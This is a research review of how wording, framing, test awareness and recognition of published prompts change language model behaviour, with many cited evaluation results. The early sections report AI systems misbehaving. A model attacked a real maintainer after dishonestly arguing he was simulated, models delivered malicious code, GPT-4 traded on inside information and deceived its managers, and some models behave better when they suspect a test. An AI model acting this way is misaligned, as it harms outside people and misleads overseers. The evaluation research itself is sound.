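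All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real. Even an unbiased model would make fewer bad arguments for a true conclusion than for a false one, because it could rely on good evidence. A fairer test would include some simulated maintainers and check whether the model made as many bad arguments that they were real. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, since all of them faced the same facts and Mythos 5 made more bad arguments than any other, including less capable Claude models.

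Anthropic, which analysed the incident separately, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had already investigated four other break-ins by Claude models, where the prompt was wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts for an outside partner's hacking exercises described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The prompts gave those models a reason to treat their targets as fictional. In AISI's incident, the maintainer had no connection to the exercise, and Mythos 5 came up with the fictional framing itself.

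### Two kinds of test

"This is a test" can mean that the people and computers in the scenario are simulated, so an attack hurts nobody, or that someone is checking whether the model behaves well. The first meaning gives a reason to attack and the second a reason to hold back. This may be why suspecting a test went with less blackmail in one experiment, while calling the target simulated was used to justify an attack in the other.

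Järviniemi and colleagues measured how suspicious models were in 100 new simulated hacking exercises, where the models could attack people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a target it believed was real.

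Newer Anthropic models did much better, with Mythos 5.1 trying to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The low attack rates could therefore reflect better values or better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot show which is right.

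A low attack rate can also result from practical obstacles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the obstacles it mentioned were mainly practical, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier.

### Rewording published scenarios

A model may also behave differently because it has seen a scenario before. Researchers publish their test prompts, and later models may train on them and on articles about how earlier models failed. One well-known prompt comes from a 2024 study by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, who found that GPT-4 would trade on inside information under pressure and then deceive its managers about it.

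Other researchers later wrote 200 versions of this prompt, 50 in each of four length groups ranging from much shorter to much longer than the original. They ran every version 100 times on each of several models and counted how often each model made the illegal trade.

- Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in any version.
- Llama 3 did so more than 85% of the time with the published prompt, but only 1% of the time with shorter ones.
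- Qwen 3 went from 0% with much shorter versions to about 30% with slightly shorter ones.
- Llama 2 traded more often as the prompt approached the published length, and stayed at a high rate with much longer versions. The published wording did not stand out from others of similar length.

The researchers concluded that the published prompt had become a trigger for some newer models. These models may be continuing a familiar story in which the AI makes the trade. The direction of the effect is surprising, since a model that recognized a famous safety test might be expected to refuse.

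Length, rather than memory, could explain the result. Rewordings of about the same length as the original also raised the rate in Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so the exact words cannot be the whole cause. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting, even if it summarizes the same facts. Separating the effects of memory and length would require new stories with the same pressures and word count but no resemblance to the published one.

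A smaller project tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models, in tests of honesty, sycophancy and attempts at persuasion. The results were noisy, partly because the project used only seven starting prompts and ran each variation four times. Larger changes in tone or framing did not reliably have larger effects than typos or formatting. The clearest exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently made models more sycophantic. This effect seemed weaker in more capable models, but that trend rested largely on a few weaker Llama models.

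One published prompt can give a misleading picture of a model. Llama 3 appeared reckless in the original insider-trading scenario but safe in the short versions. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but that result alone does not show how far the improvement extends to unfamiliar situations.

### Telling the explanations apart

These results leave at least three explanations for why a scenario's presentation changes a model's behaviour. The model may play the character the scene calls for, it may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching, or it may recognize a familiar prompt. They can all operate at once, but they predict different responses to a change in the scenario:

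| Change, with everything else held fixed | Playing a character | Behaving better when watched | Recognizing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retell a published scenario with new names, wording and setting | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| Give the AI in the scene a record of careful conduct | Better behaviour | Little change | Little change |
| Add a sign of monitoring that the character would not know about | Little change | Better behaviour | Little change |

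The sign of monitoring has to come from outside the story because a character may also behave better when watched. If the character learns that a manager reads its email, both of the first two explanations predict restraint. A formatting detail typical of safety tests would mean nothing to the character, so it could affect the output only if the model itself recognized a test.

No single explanation fits all the existing evidence. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test, so suspicion of being tested can explain little of its conduct, though it might explain the restraint of newer models. Memory of a published prompt poorly explains the attack on a maintainer whom the model had found for itself. Playing a determined hacker explains the attack better, but the attack also fits AISI's suggestion that training rewarded finishing tasks over judging evidence honestly. Researchers could test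 these two explanations by giving the model a dull task with no hacker role, which it could finish only by reaching a false conclusion. If it still reached that conclusion, the hacker role would not be necessary for this kind of behavior.

A good experiment would assign these changes at random and use scenarios where the model misbehaves about half the time, so that the rate can move in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would require about 90 runs in each group, compared with the 25 that AISI used for each version of its summary.

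The most useful comparison for Opus 5.5 would keep the same hacking exercises but make them harder to distinguish from real work. UK AISI found that earlier Anthropic models considered that they were in a test less often when the setting was more realistic. If Opus 5.5 no longer recognized the exercises as tests, even when asked afterwards, and still never attacked, better training would be the more likely reason. If its attack rate rose towards that of Mythos 5, its earlier rate of zero would mostly have reflected its ability to spot a test.

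## Same facts in different words

A prompt that calls a scenario real adds a claim, which may justify a different answer. A stricter test changes the wording but none of the facts, so a consistent judge would give the same answer both times.

These experiments follow Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, in which 72% of people preferred the certain outcome to the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when the options were described in terms of deaths. Each person saw one wording, so the result shows a difference between groups. Researchers can give both wordings to the same language model in separate conversations, but they also have to give it the same wording more than once, because sampling alone can change an answer.

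### Gains and losses

Zhang, Cui and colleagues applied this idea to advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026). They built 240 scenarios about risky decisions in health, money, law, and education or work. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

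The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording produced a more cautious answer than the gain wording, either "uncertain" instead of "yes" or "no" instead of "uncertain". GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation 63% of the time, and the other six models 22% to 33% of the time.

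The loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, especially when success was unlikely. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and by 0.11 points at 80%. Human raters who did not know which wording a model had received noticed a similar shift in 140 pairs of answers.

To measure the effect of chance, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran three models three times on each version. Two runs with the same wording gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time. When one run used a gain wording and the other a loss wording, the recommendations differed an average of 34.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.5% for GPT-4o mini.

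The two probabilities add up to 100%, so both wordings state the same facts. A real user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried, and a good adviser might respond by saying more about the downside, but that possible worry is a weak reason to change the recommendation. The scenarios have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show which wording led to better advice.

### Questions that lean towards an answer

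Patients often ask questions that suggest what they expect to hear. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models clinical trial abstracts with a question such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then classified each answer by the direction of the evidence it reported.

Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positively worded question. The change in wording therefore accounts for about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, since the other 24 appeared when the same question was repeated. A researcher who hadn't repeated the question might have attributed all 28 points to framing.

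The gap was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-turn conversations, in which the user described a friend's good or bad experience and finally decided to take or avoid the treatment. The friend's experience is new evidence, though it should carry little weight compared with clinical trials. Each answer also becomes context for the next, so an early difference can grow. Medical terms and plain language produced about the same gap.

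Some of the paired questions are not equivalent. Studies can show that a treatment is both good for a condition and harmful, so answering "yes" to both questions would be consistent. But the largest effect came from "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?", which are about the same quantity.

### Negation in moral dilemmas

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. They showed the model either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and required it to agree or disagree. They counted agreement with the first statement, or disagreement with the second, as support for the robbery.

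| Models | Support when the statement says "should" | Support when it says "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models' raw answers suggest that they responded as though the word "not" were missing. They agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements 23% of the time. The second column counts disagreement with "should not" as support, so it shows 77% support, and their answers seem to reverse.

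The small models' support rose to 100% with a longer negative wording, which stated that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. This wording also mentions the daughter and adds a condition, so negation alone cannot explain the 76-point rise from the plain "should" statement.

The agree-or-disagree format also overstates support. Two people read 198 of the answers and found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not really endorse the action. In 13% of the 198, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision, which the format required it to give first. Elkins and Chun used these readings to estimate genuine support across all the models, and got 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". This gap is much smaller than the one for the small models and in the opposite direction, though the estimate rests on a small sample.

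### Gossip rewritten as hard news

Language models might be more likely to label a true story fake when it reads like gossip. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge whether articles were real or fake from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of real celebrity stories fake, compared with 7.4% of real hard news. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the real celebrity stories and 12.1% of the real hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear gap between the two categories.

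Celebrity stories differ from hard news in both subject and style. To separate the effect of style from that of subject, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real gossip articles as hard news while keeping their main claims. DeepSeek wrongly called five of the originals and five of the rewrites fake, with three errors corrected and three new. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16, with two corrected and seven new.

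The seven-to-two split is weak evidence that the rewrite made GPT-5.2 more suspicious, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the style made no difference. DeepSeek's judgements also change without any rewriting. Lai repeated the same prompt for the 249 real celebrity stories that DeepSeek had labelled fake, and its answer changed on 94 of them, even at a temperature of 0.

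A sober style was evidently not enough to make these stories credible. In a sample of 85 errors, the models' most common reason was that nobody could verify claims about private life. Another was that entertainment journalism is unreliable. The second reason can be sound, because genre is evidence if gossip is false more often than hard news. A judge who uses that evidence will reject more gossip stories that are true, but should not change the verdict when only the style changes.

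### Telling a model what to look for

A prompt can also direct attention to one possible answer. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it uncertain. For example, "A man is asleep on a train" contradicts "The man is driving". One prompt was neutral, and each of the others directed attention to one of the three possible answers. The correct answer depends only on the two sentences, so it was the same under all four prompts.

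| Model | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, support prompt | Correct, contradiction prompt | Correct, uncertainty prompt | Pairs whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 47.6% | 37.8% | 45.8% | 42.2% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% | 75.4% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 61.4% | 71.0% | 52.0% | 35.0% |

The last column counts any change across the four prompts, so its values would be higher than those from comparing two prompts, even if each prompt had the same effect.

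The models tended to find the relation that the prompt emphasized. Qwen3 recognized 81% of contradictions with the neutral prompt, 97% with the contradiction prompt and 54% with the uncertainty prompt. Its overall accuracy barely rose with the contradiction prompt because the model became worse at recognizing the other two relations.

Mistral gained more, with accuracy rising by almost nine points. It had found only 19% of contradictions under the neutral prompt, and the contradiction prompt partly corrected this. A leading instruction can therefore improve a model's answers if it happens to oppose an existing bias, but a user would need to test the model on questions with known answers to find out which way it is biased.

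### Hearsay and stated facts

Some changes in wording alter the strength of the evidence. "Someone said that the road is closed" is weaker evidence of a closed road than "The road is closed." *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) tested whether models make this distinction.

Each item has a short description of a scene, a statement that may be true of it, and an extra sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. Jhang gives the example of wet ground and people holding umbrellas, which suggest rain until one learns of a water-splashing festival nearby. A model first gave the probability of the statement without the extra sentence and then, in separate conversations, with the sentence introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

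Jhang measures how far the probability moves in the expected direction, averaged over one strengthening sentence and one weakening sentence:

movement = ½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

Here p₀ is the probability without an extra sentence, p₊ the probability after the strengthening sentence and p₋ the probability after the weakening one. The starting probability cancels out, so the movement is half the difference between p₊ and p₋. Suppose a model gives 50% at first, 80% after the strengthening sentence and 30% after the weakening one. The movement is 25 points. If the same sentences, worded as hearsay, lead to 74% and 34%, the movement is 20 points, and the gap between the two wordings is 5 points.

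Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, the movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points. When the prompt presented it as hearsay, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points (11% to 37%) smaller in 13 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B, showed no clear difference.

Some discount is reasonable. Suppose the speaker is passing on a fact with probability r, and otherwise the remark has no bearing on the matter. A consistent judge would then report:

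p(after hearsay) = r × p(after the stated fact) + (1 − r) × p₀

Under this rule, the movement shrinks by a share of 1 − r, so discounts of 11% to 37% would fit speakers who are reliable 89% to 63% of the time. That is plausible for an unnamed "someone". But the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, not how far, so the results cannot show whether the models moved too much or too little with either wording.

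The rule also implies that hearsay should reduce the effects of strengthening and weakening sentences by the same share, but in some models it did not. For OLMo 2 7B, hearsay cut the average effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points and left the effect of weakening ones almost unchanged. For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, it mainly reduced the effect of weakening sentences, from 24.7 to 16.5 points.

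Reversals are harder to defend. A weighted average of the old probability and the fully updated one lies between them, so under this rule hearsay cannot push the probability the wrong way. A reversal would make sense if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false, as a habitual liar might be, but nothing in the prompt suggests that.

Hearsay raised the reversal rate in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports it. The rate rose from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that hearsay shrinks updates and changes the direction of some.

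Random variation may explain part of this. OLMo 2's answers to the same prompt differed by 7.7 points on average between two runs. If the typical movement shrinks while this variation stays the same, more answers will fall on the wrong side of the starting probability by chance. This explanation works less well for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose measured movement differed by only 1.4 points between runs. Mistaken labels could also cause some reversals, but they would affect both wordings equally, so they would not explain the rise.

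### Remedies and what they cost

The largest improvement in the gain-loss experiment came when Zhang and colleagues restated each probability in the prompt in full, for example as a 60% chance that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it will not. The share of recommendations that changed between the gain and loss prompts fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This drop was almost inevitable because both prompts now contained the same sentence, so the experiment was comparing two runs of a single prompt, which differ about 7% of the time anyway.

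Restating the probability in a neutral form protects users from the effects of their own wording, but it does not make the model better at recognizing that the two versions are equivalent. The restatement adds only a few words to the prompt, but a person or another program must first find the probability and work out its complement. Many differences in wording have no such neutral form.

An instruction is easier to add but less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing, recommendations still changed 22.8% of the time. In smaller models, instructions can make the problem worse. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasize particular values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to be more vivid. Three open models with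 7 to 8 billion parameters changed their decisions in 22% to 32% of cases. The vivid versions had no more effect than ordinary paraphrases.

Adding an instruction to be objective raised the rate to between 51% and 53%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning also brought it to about half. Two coin tosses differ half the time, so these prompts may have made the decisions close to random instead of making the models more sensitive to framing. Reasoning may help stronger models. Elkins and Chun scored each model from 0 (the same level of support under every wording) to 1 (a complete reversal). A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, and the version without reasoning scored 0.47. Because these are different versions of the model, the comparison does not show what asking for reasoning would do. Reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive.

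Hwang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. They added a direction taken from each model's account of its own values and removed four directions along which time horizon and vividness normally shift its hidden state. When they combined this with a prompt to rely on core values, the share of decisions that changed fell to between 13% and 21%. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models do not have. Stability is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a model that always ruled for the same side would never change its decision.

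Another approach is to make the model consider the opposite wording. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applies this to stereotypes, where "men are more rational" and "women are more emotional" can express the same prejudice. The model is given an alternative wording of the question, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and then revises its first answer. Across eight models, this cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on one benchmark, and overall bias by 93%. The method adds several steps to each question. The correct answer to every question in that test was "Unknown", so a method that only made models more reluctant to answer would also have scored well.

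Assigning a role takes little effort, but the results did not carry over from one model to another. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news, the model corrected 77 of 155 false alarms with no detectable loss in its ability to spot fake stories. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.2 was given the same role and corrected 3 of 33 false alarms but introduced 7 new ones. A user would have to test such a role on each new model.

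Extreme probabilities leave little room for further evidence to move a forecast. To reduce them, Jhang had the model give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. For Qwen3 8B, this cut the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% from 29.6% to 4.3%. It also reduced how far stated facts moved the model's forecasts, from 18.6 to 10.7 points, so the answers became less extreme partly by becoming less responsive. Claude Sonnet 5.5's forecasts moved about as much as before, with no measurable drop, but its share of extreme answers fell only from 24.0% to 17.5%.

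A user can check how wording affects a forecast by asking for the probability that an event will happen and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it will not. Suppose the answers are 65% and 45%. They add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. The second answer implies a 55% chance that the event will happen, and averaging this with the first gives 60%. Asking both ways takes twice as many calls to the model, and averaging fully cancels only errors that raise or lower both answers by the same amount. If the model overestimates the chance of the event under both wordings, the average will also be too high.

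## Personas, incentives and tone in trials with known answers

A model can answer consistently across wordings and still be wrong, so researchers test whether a framing improves accuracy by using questions with known answers, or forecasting questions that they score once the outcome is known. In these trials, polite requests, promised tips and expert roles have usually made little difference to the average accuracy of the more capable models, though they often change individual answers. Most forecasting prompts also had no detectable effect, and the prompts with the clearest effects made forecasts worse.

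### "Please" and "I order you"

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) compared a polite request ("Please answer the following question") with a command ("I order you to answer the following question"). GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each answered every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, 100 times with each wording.

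On some questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points between the two wordings. It did better on some questions with the polite request and on others with the command, and the differences balanced out over the whole set. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and another 20% of the time when the prompt says "please", and these figures are reversed with the command. Its average accuracy is 50% either way, although its accuracy on each question changes by 60 points.

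Chance cannot explain a gap that large. With 100 runs per wording, the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 7 points. But the change in the model's probabilities may be small. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model nearly always chose its most probable token. If two answers are almost equally probable, a slight shift towards one of them can change nearly all 100 responses.

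The size of an effect also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A model that gets a question right 60 times in 100 passes if the standard is a majority, but fails if the standard is no errors. Under the strictest standard, most versions of the prompt did little better than random guessing. Removing the formatting instruction lowered performance, whereas politeness had almost no overall effect. Wording made large differences on single questions, but these are of little practical help because a user can't tell in advance which wording will suit a question.

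### Tips and stray spaces

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) added short phrases to 11,000 classification questions, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic or a sentence is grammatical. Some phrases promised a tip for a perfect response. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two sizes of Llama 2 and from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
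|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| A refusal to tip | 35.3 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| A $1 tip | 52.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| A $10 tip | 52.6 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| A $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Promising a tip improved the smallest model by up to 11 points, but it made the 70-billion-parameter model worse and hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Advice to promise a tip, based on the smallest model, would have been wrong for the other two.

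Adding a single space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%, a net loss of about 20 answers. A space gives no clue about who wrote a text, so the theory that models infer a likely author does not explain these changes. Some of them may not be due to the space, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of 0. Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects, and every request for a particular output format changed at least 10% of answers.

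When different framings lead to different mistakes, combining the answers can help. Salinas and Morstatter took the most common answer across several output formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 79.9% with this method and 79.6% with the best single format. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 69.3% and 68.8%. The gains are small, and each question takes several calls to the model.

### Urgency and deep breaths

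A smaller experiment tested nine opening phrases on six open models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives the typical change in score for four of the phrases, as a percentage of the score without any phrase.

| Opening phrase | Hard science questions | Python programming | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is urgent | −6.8% | +1.5% | −0.9% |
| Answer as a PhD-level expert | −1.8% | −1.5% | −12.0% |
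| Take a deep breath | −2.3% | +1.0% | +2.4% |
| You're the best at this | −3.3% | +3.6% | −2.8% |

The experimenter concluded that "take a deep breath" was the most reliable of the nine phrases. However, each test ran only once, and the gains from that phrase were smaller than the average standard errors of the scores, which were 8.6%, 2.8% and 4.0% for the three columns. The 12% loss with the expert phrase is harder to dismiss, but the full results contain 27 such figures, and the most extreme of 27 noisy figures will usually overstate the true effect. The effects also varied by model family. Urgency raised the typical score of the Llama models by 18% and slightly lowered the scores of the others.

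Tone has a clearer effect when a prompt gives the model a choice about what to do. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as one to argue only that remote work improves productivity and another to argue only that it reduces productivity. With no added phrase, the models typically covered both sides. When a short phrase claiming authority or urgency came before the second instruction, they shifted towards following the second instruction. Random text of the same length did not have this effect. Claims of authority worked best, followed by appeals to fairness or rapport, then emotional appeals, then fictional settings.

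The models therefore do respond to tone. A supervisor's urgency is a reason to do one task before another but not evidence about the answer to a chemistry question.

### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Giving a model a role, such as the expert role many prompting guides recommend, did not improve performance on average in an early large test. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions and found that the effect of any particular role was largely random.

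*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat better results with nine newer open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some roles were fixed for each task, such as an expert in biology. For others, a separate model read each question and named an expert at one of three levels of detail, for example an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

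An expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with the middle level of detail, which improved performance on 37% of tasks and harmed it on none. Gemma 2 27B did worse with the most specialized experts, which harmed performance on 22% of tasks and improved it on 11%. More education or closer expertise raised scores only sometimes.

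The persona theory predicts these modest results for post-trained models, because developers already train the Assistant to answer correctly. A base model has more room to improve, because the author it imitates by default may not know the answer.

The theory does not predict that names and favourite colours should matter much in a mathematics test. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models, for example, that they were named Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers' measure takes the worst result from a group of twelve names or six colours, so it tends to be negative even if none of them has any effect. If each name's score had an independent error of about 2 points, the worst of twelve would typically be about 3 points too low. That could explain many small losses, but not one of almost 30 points. The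 researchers also tried prompts designed to make models ignore such details, but these worked only for the largest models.

### When the scoring creates the effect

A program usually marks the answers in these trials, and it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. One common method compares the probabilities of the answer options as the next piece of text and takes the highest as the model's choice, without reading a full answer. If a new prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would go on to name. Another method searches the response for a fixed pattern and marks the response wrong if the pattern is missing.

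In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the usual methods of marking answers. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six tests. They marked the answers with those methods where possible, and also with a second language model that saw the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same.

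The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B on a set of school science questions. Under the usual scoring, its accuracy across the 12 prompts ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more stable, and the average correlation between their rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

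Some answers can be marked without an AI judge. For mathematics, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. People also marked a sample of the answers and largely agreed with the judge.

Better scoring removes most of the variation in average scores, but these human marks show that a lot of real variation remains on individual hard questions. For 50 questions from each test, people read a model's answers to all 12 versions of the prompt. On the school science test, the model was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, the test that the Wharton researchers used, this was true of only 52%. On the other 48%, whether the model was right depended on the prompt, even though its average score was stable.

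Answer formatting may affect the results on names and colours, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues extracted answers by searching for fixed patterns. A model playing Gustavo might solve a problem correctly but give the answer in a form that the program does not recognize. Salinas and Morstatter also used a program to read answers, so a tip could have improved the smallest model's formatting rather than its judgement. People or a capable model would need to reread the answers to find out. Forecasts are easier to score because the answer is a number, though a prompt can still affect the results by making a model refuse difficult questions.

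### Programming problems told as stories

Marking code causes few disputes, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) used such tests to find out whether rewriting a programming problem as a story helps a model solve it. A model first chooses a suitable type of algorithm and a genre, such as a fantasy adventure. It then writes a story that includes the task, the constraints and some example inputs and outputs. The same model or another one then writes code from the story.

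The measure was pass@10, the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts. Across 11 models and three sets of problems, stories raised it by an average of 18.7% relative to ten attempts at the original problem. The table shows the average pass@10, as a percentage, for the eight open models.

| Version of the problem | HumanEval (easier) | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
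| Original | 81.3 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Paraphrase | 83.8 | 27.2 | 19.3 |
| Story written without choosing an algorithm or genre | 91.9 | 30.7 | 26.9 |
| Full story method | 89.8 | 32.2 | 27.4 |

Paraphrases helped only a little, so new wording alone does not explain the gain. Choosing a genre and an algorithm first made little difference either. Jang and colleagues then mixed parts of different stories, for example combining the task from one with the constraints from another. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did better with these mixed stories than with the original problems, though not as well as with coherent stories. Much of the benefit may therefore come from laying out the requirements clearly, which can also be done without a story.

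To test genre directly, Jang and colleagues had Gemini write the problems in 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a divorce decree and a gravestone inscription. Gemini solved fewer of these than of the problems written in genres it had chosen itself. They concluded that models reason best in a suitable genre. Alternatively, the rewritten problems may have been harder to understand, since a gravestone inscription, for example, is poorly suited to explaining the permitted range of an input. Testing whether people could solve both versions equally well would help separate these explanations.

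Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the stories for the open models in the table and may have passed on some of its understanding of the problems. When open models wrote the stories, the average on Codeforces was 22% to 24%, above the 18% for the original problems. On LiveCodeBench it was 26% to 29%, compared with 26% for the original problems. The commercial models wrote their own stories and also improved, from 45.7% to 50.7% on LiveCodeBench.

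Variety among attempts also raises pass@10. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts will include a success 65% of the time, but ten identical attempts will succeed only 10% of the time. The ten attempts at the original problem used the same prompt and a low temperature of 0.2, so they were probably similar. The story method used five stories, each with and without the original problem attached. With only one to four attempts, stories did not reliably do better than the original.

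Newer models gained less. With five attempts at each of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, stories helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve one more problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 three more and GPT-5.4 mini four more. A programming problem, unlike a question about the future, also contains everything needed to solve it, so these results are weak evidence for writing forecasts as stories.

### Thirty-eight forecasting prompts

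The most thorough test of framing in forecasting is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote it, are known for their research on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The study used 100 yes/no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher a week later.

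The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered every question with every prompt at a temperature of 0. The table shows how eight of the prompts changed the Brier score, where a negative number means better forecasts.

| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score |
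|---|---|
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |
| Reason in explicitly Bayesian steps | +0.030 |
| Promise of a tip | +0.006 |
| The forecast is very important to the user | +0.004 |
| Superforecaster persona | −0.001 |
| Take a deep breath | −0.005 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Out of 100 similar cases, how many would turn out this way? | −0.014 |

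Only the first two differed significantly from the control after Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts. Across all prompts, the models' average Brier score was about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. An increase of 0.03 would remove most of that advantage.

The correction is needed because a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With 37 useless prompts, about two would look significant by luck, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85%. The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with:

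(i / number of tests) × 0.05

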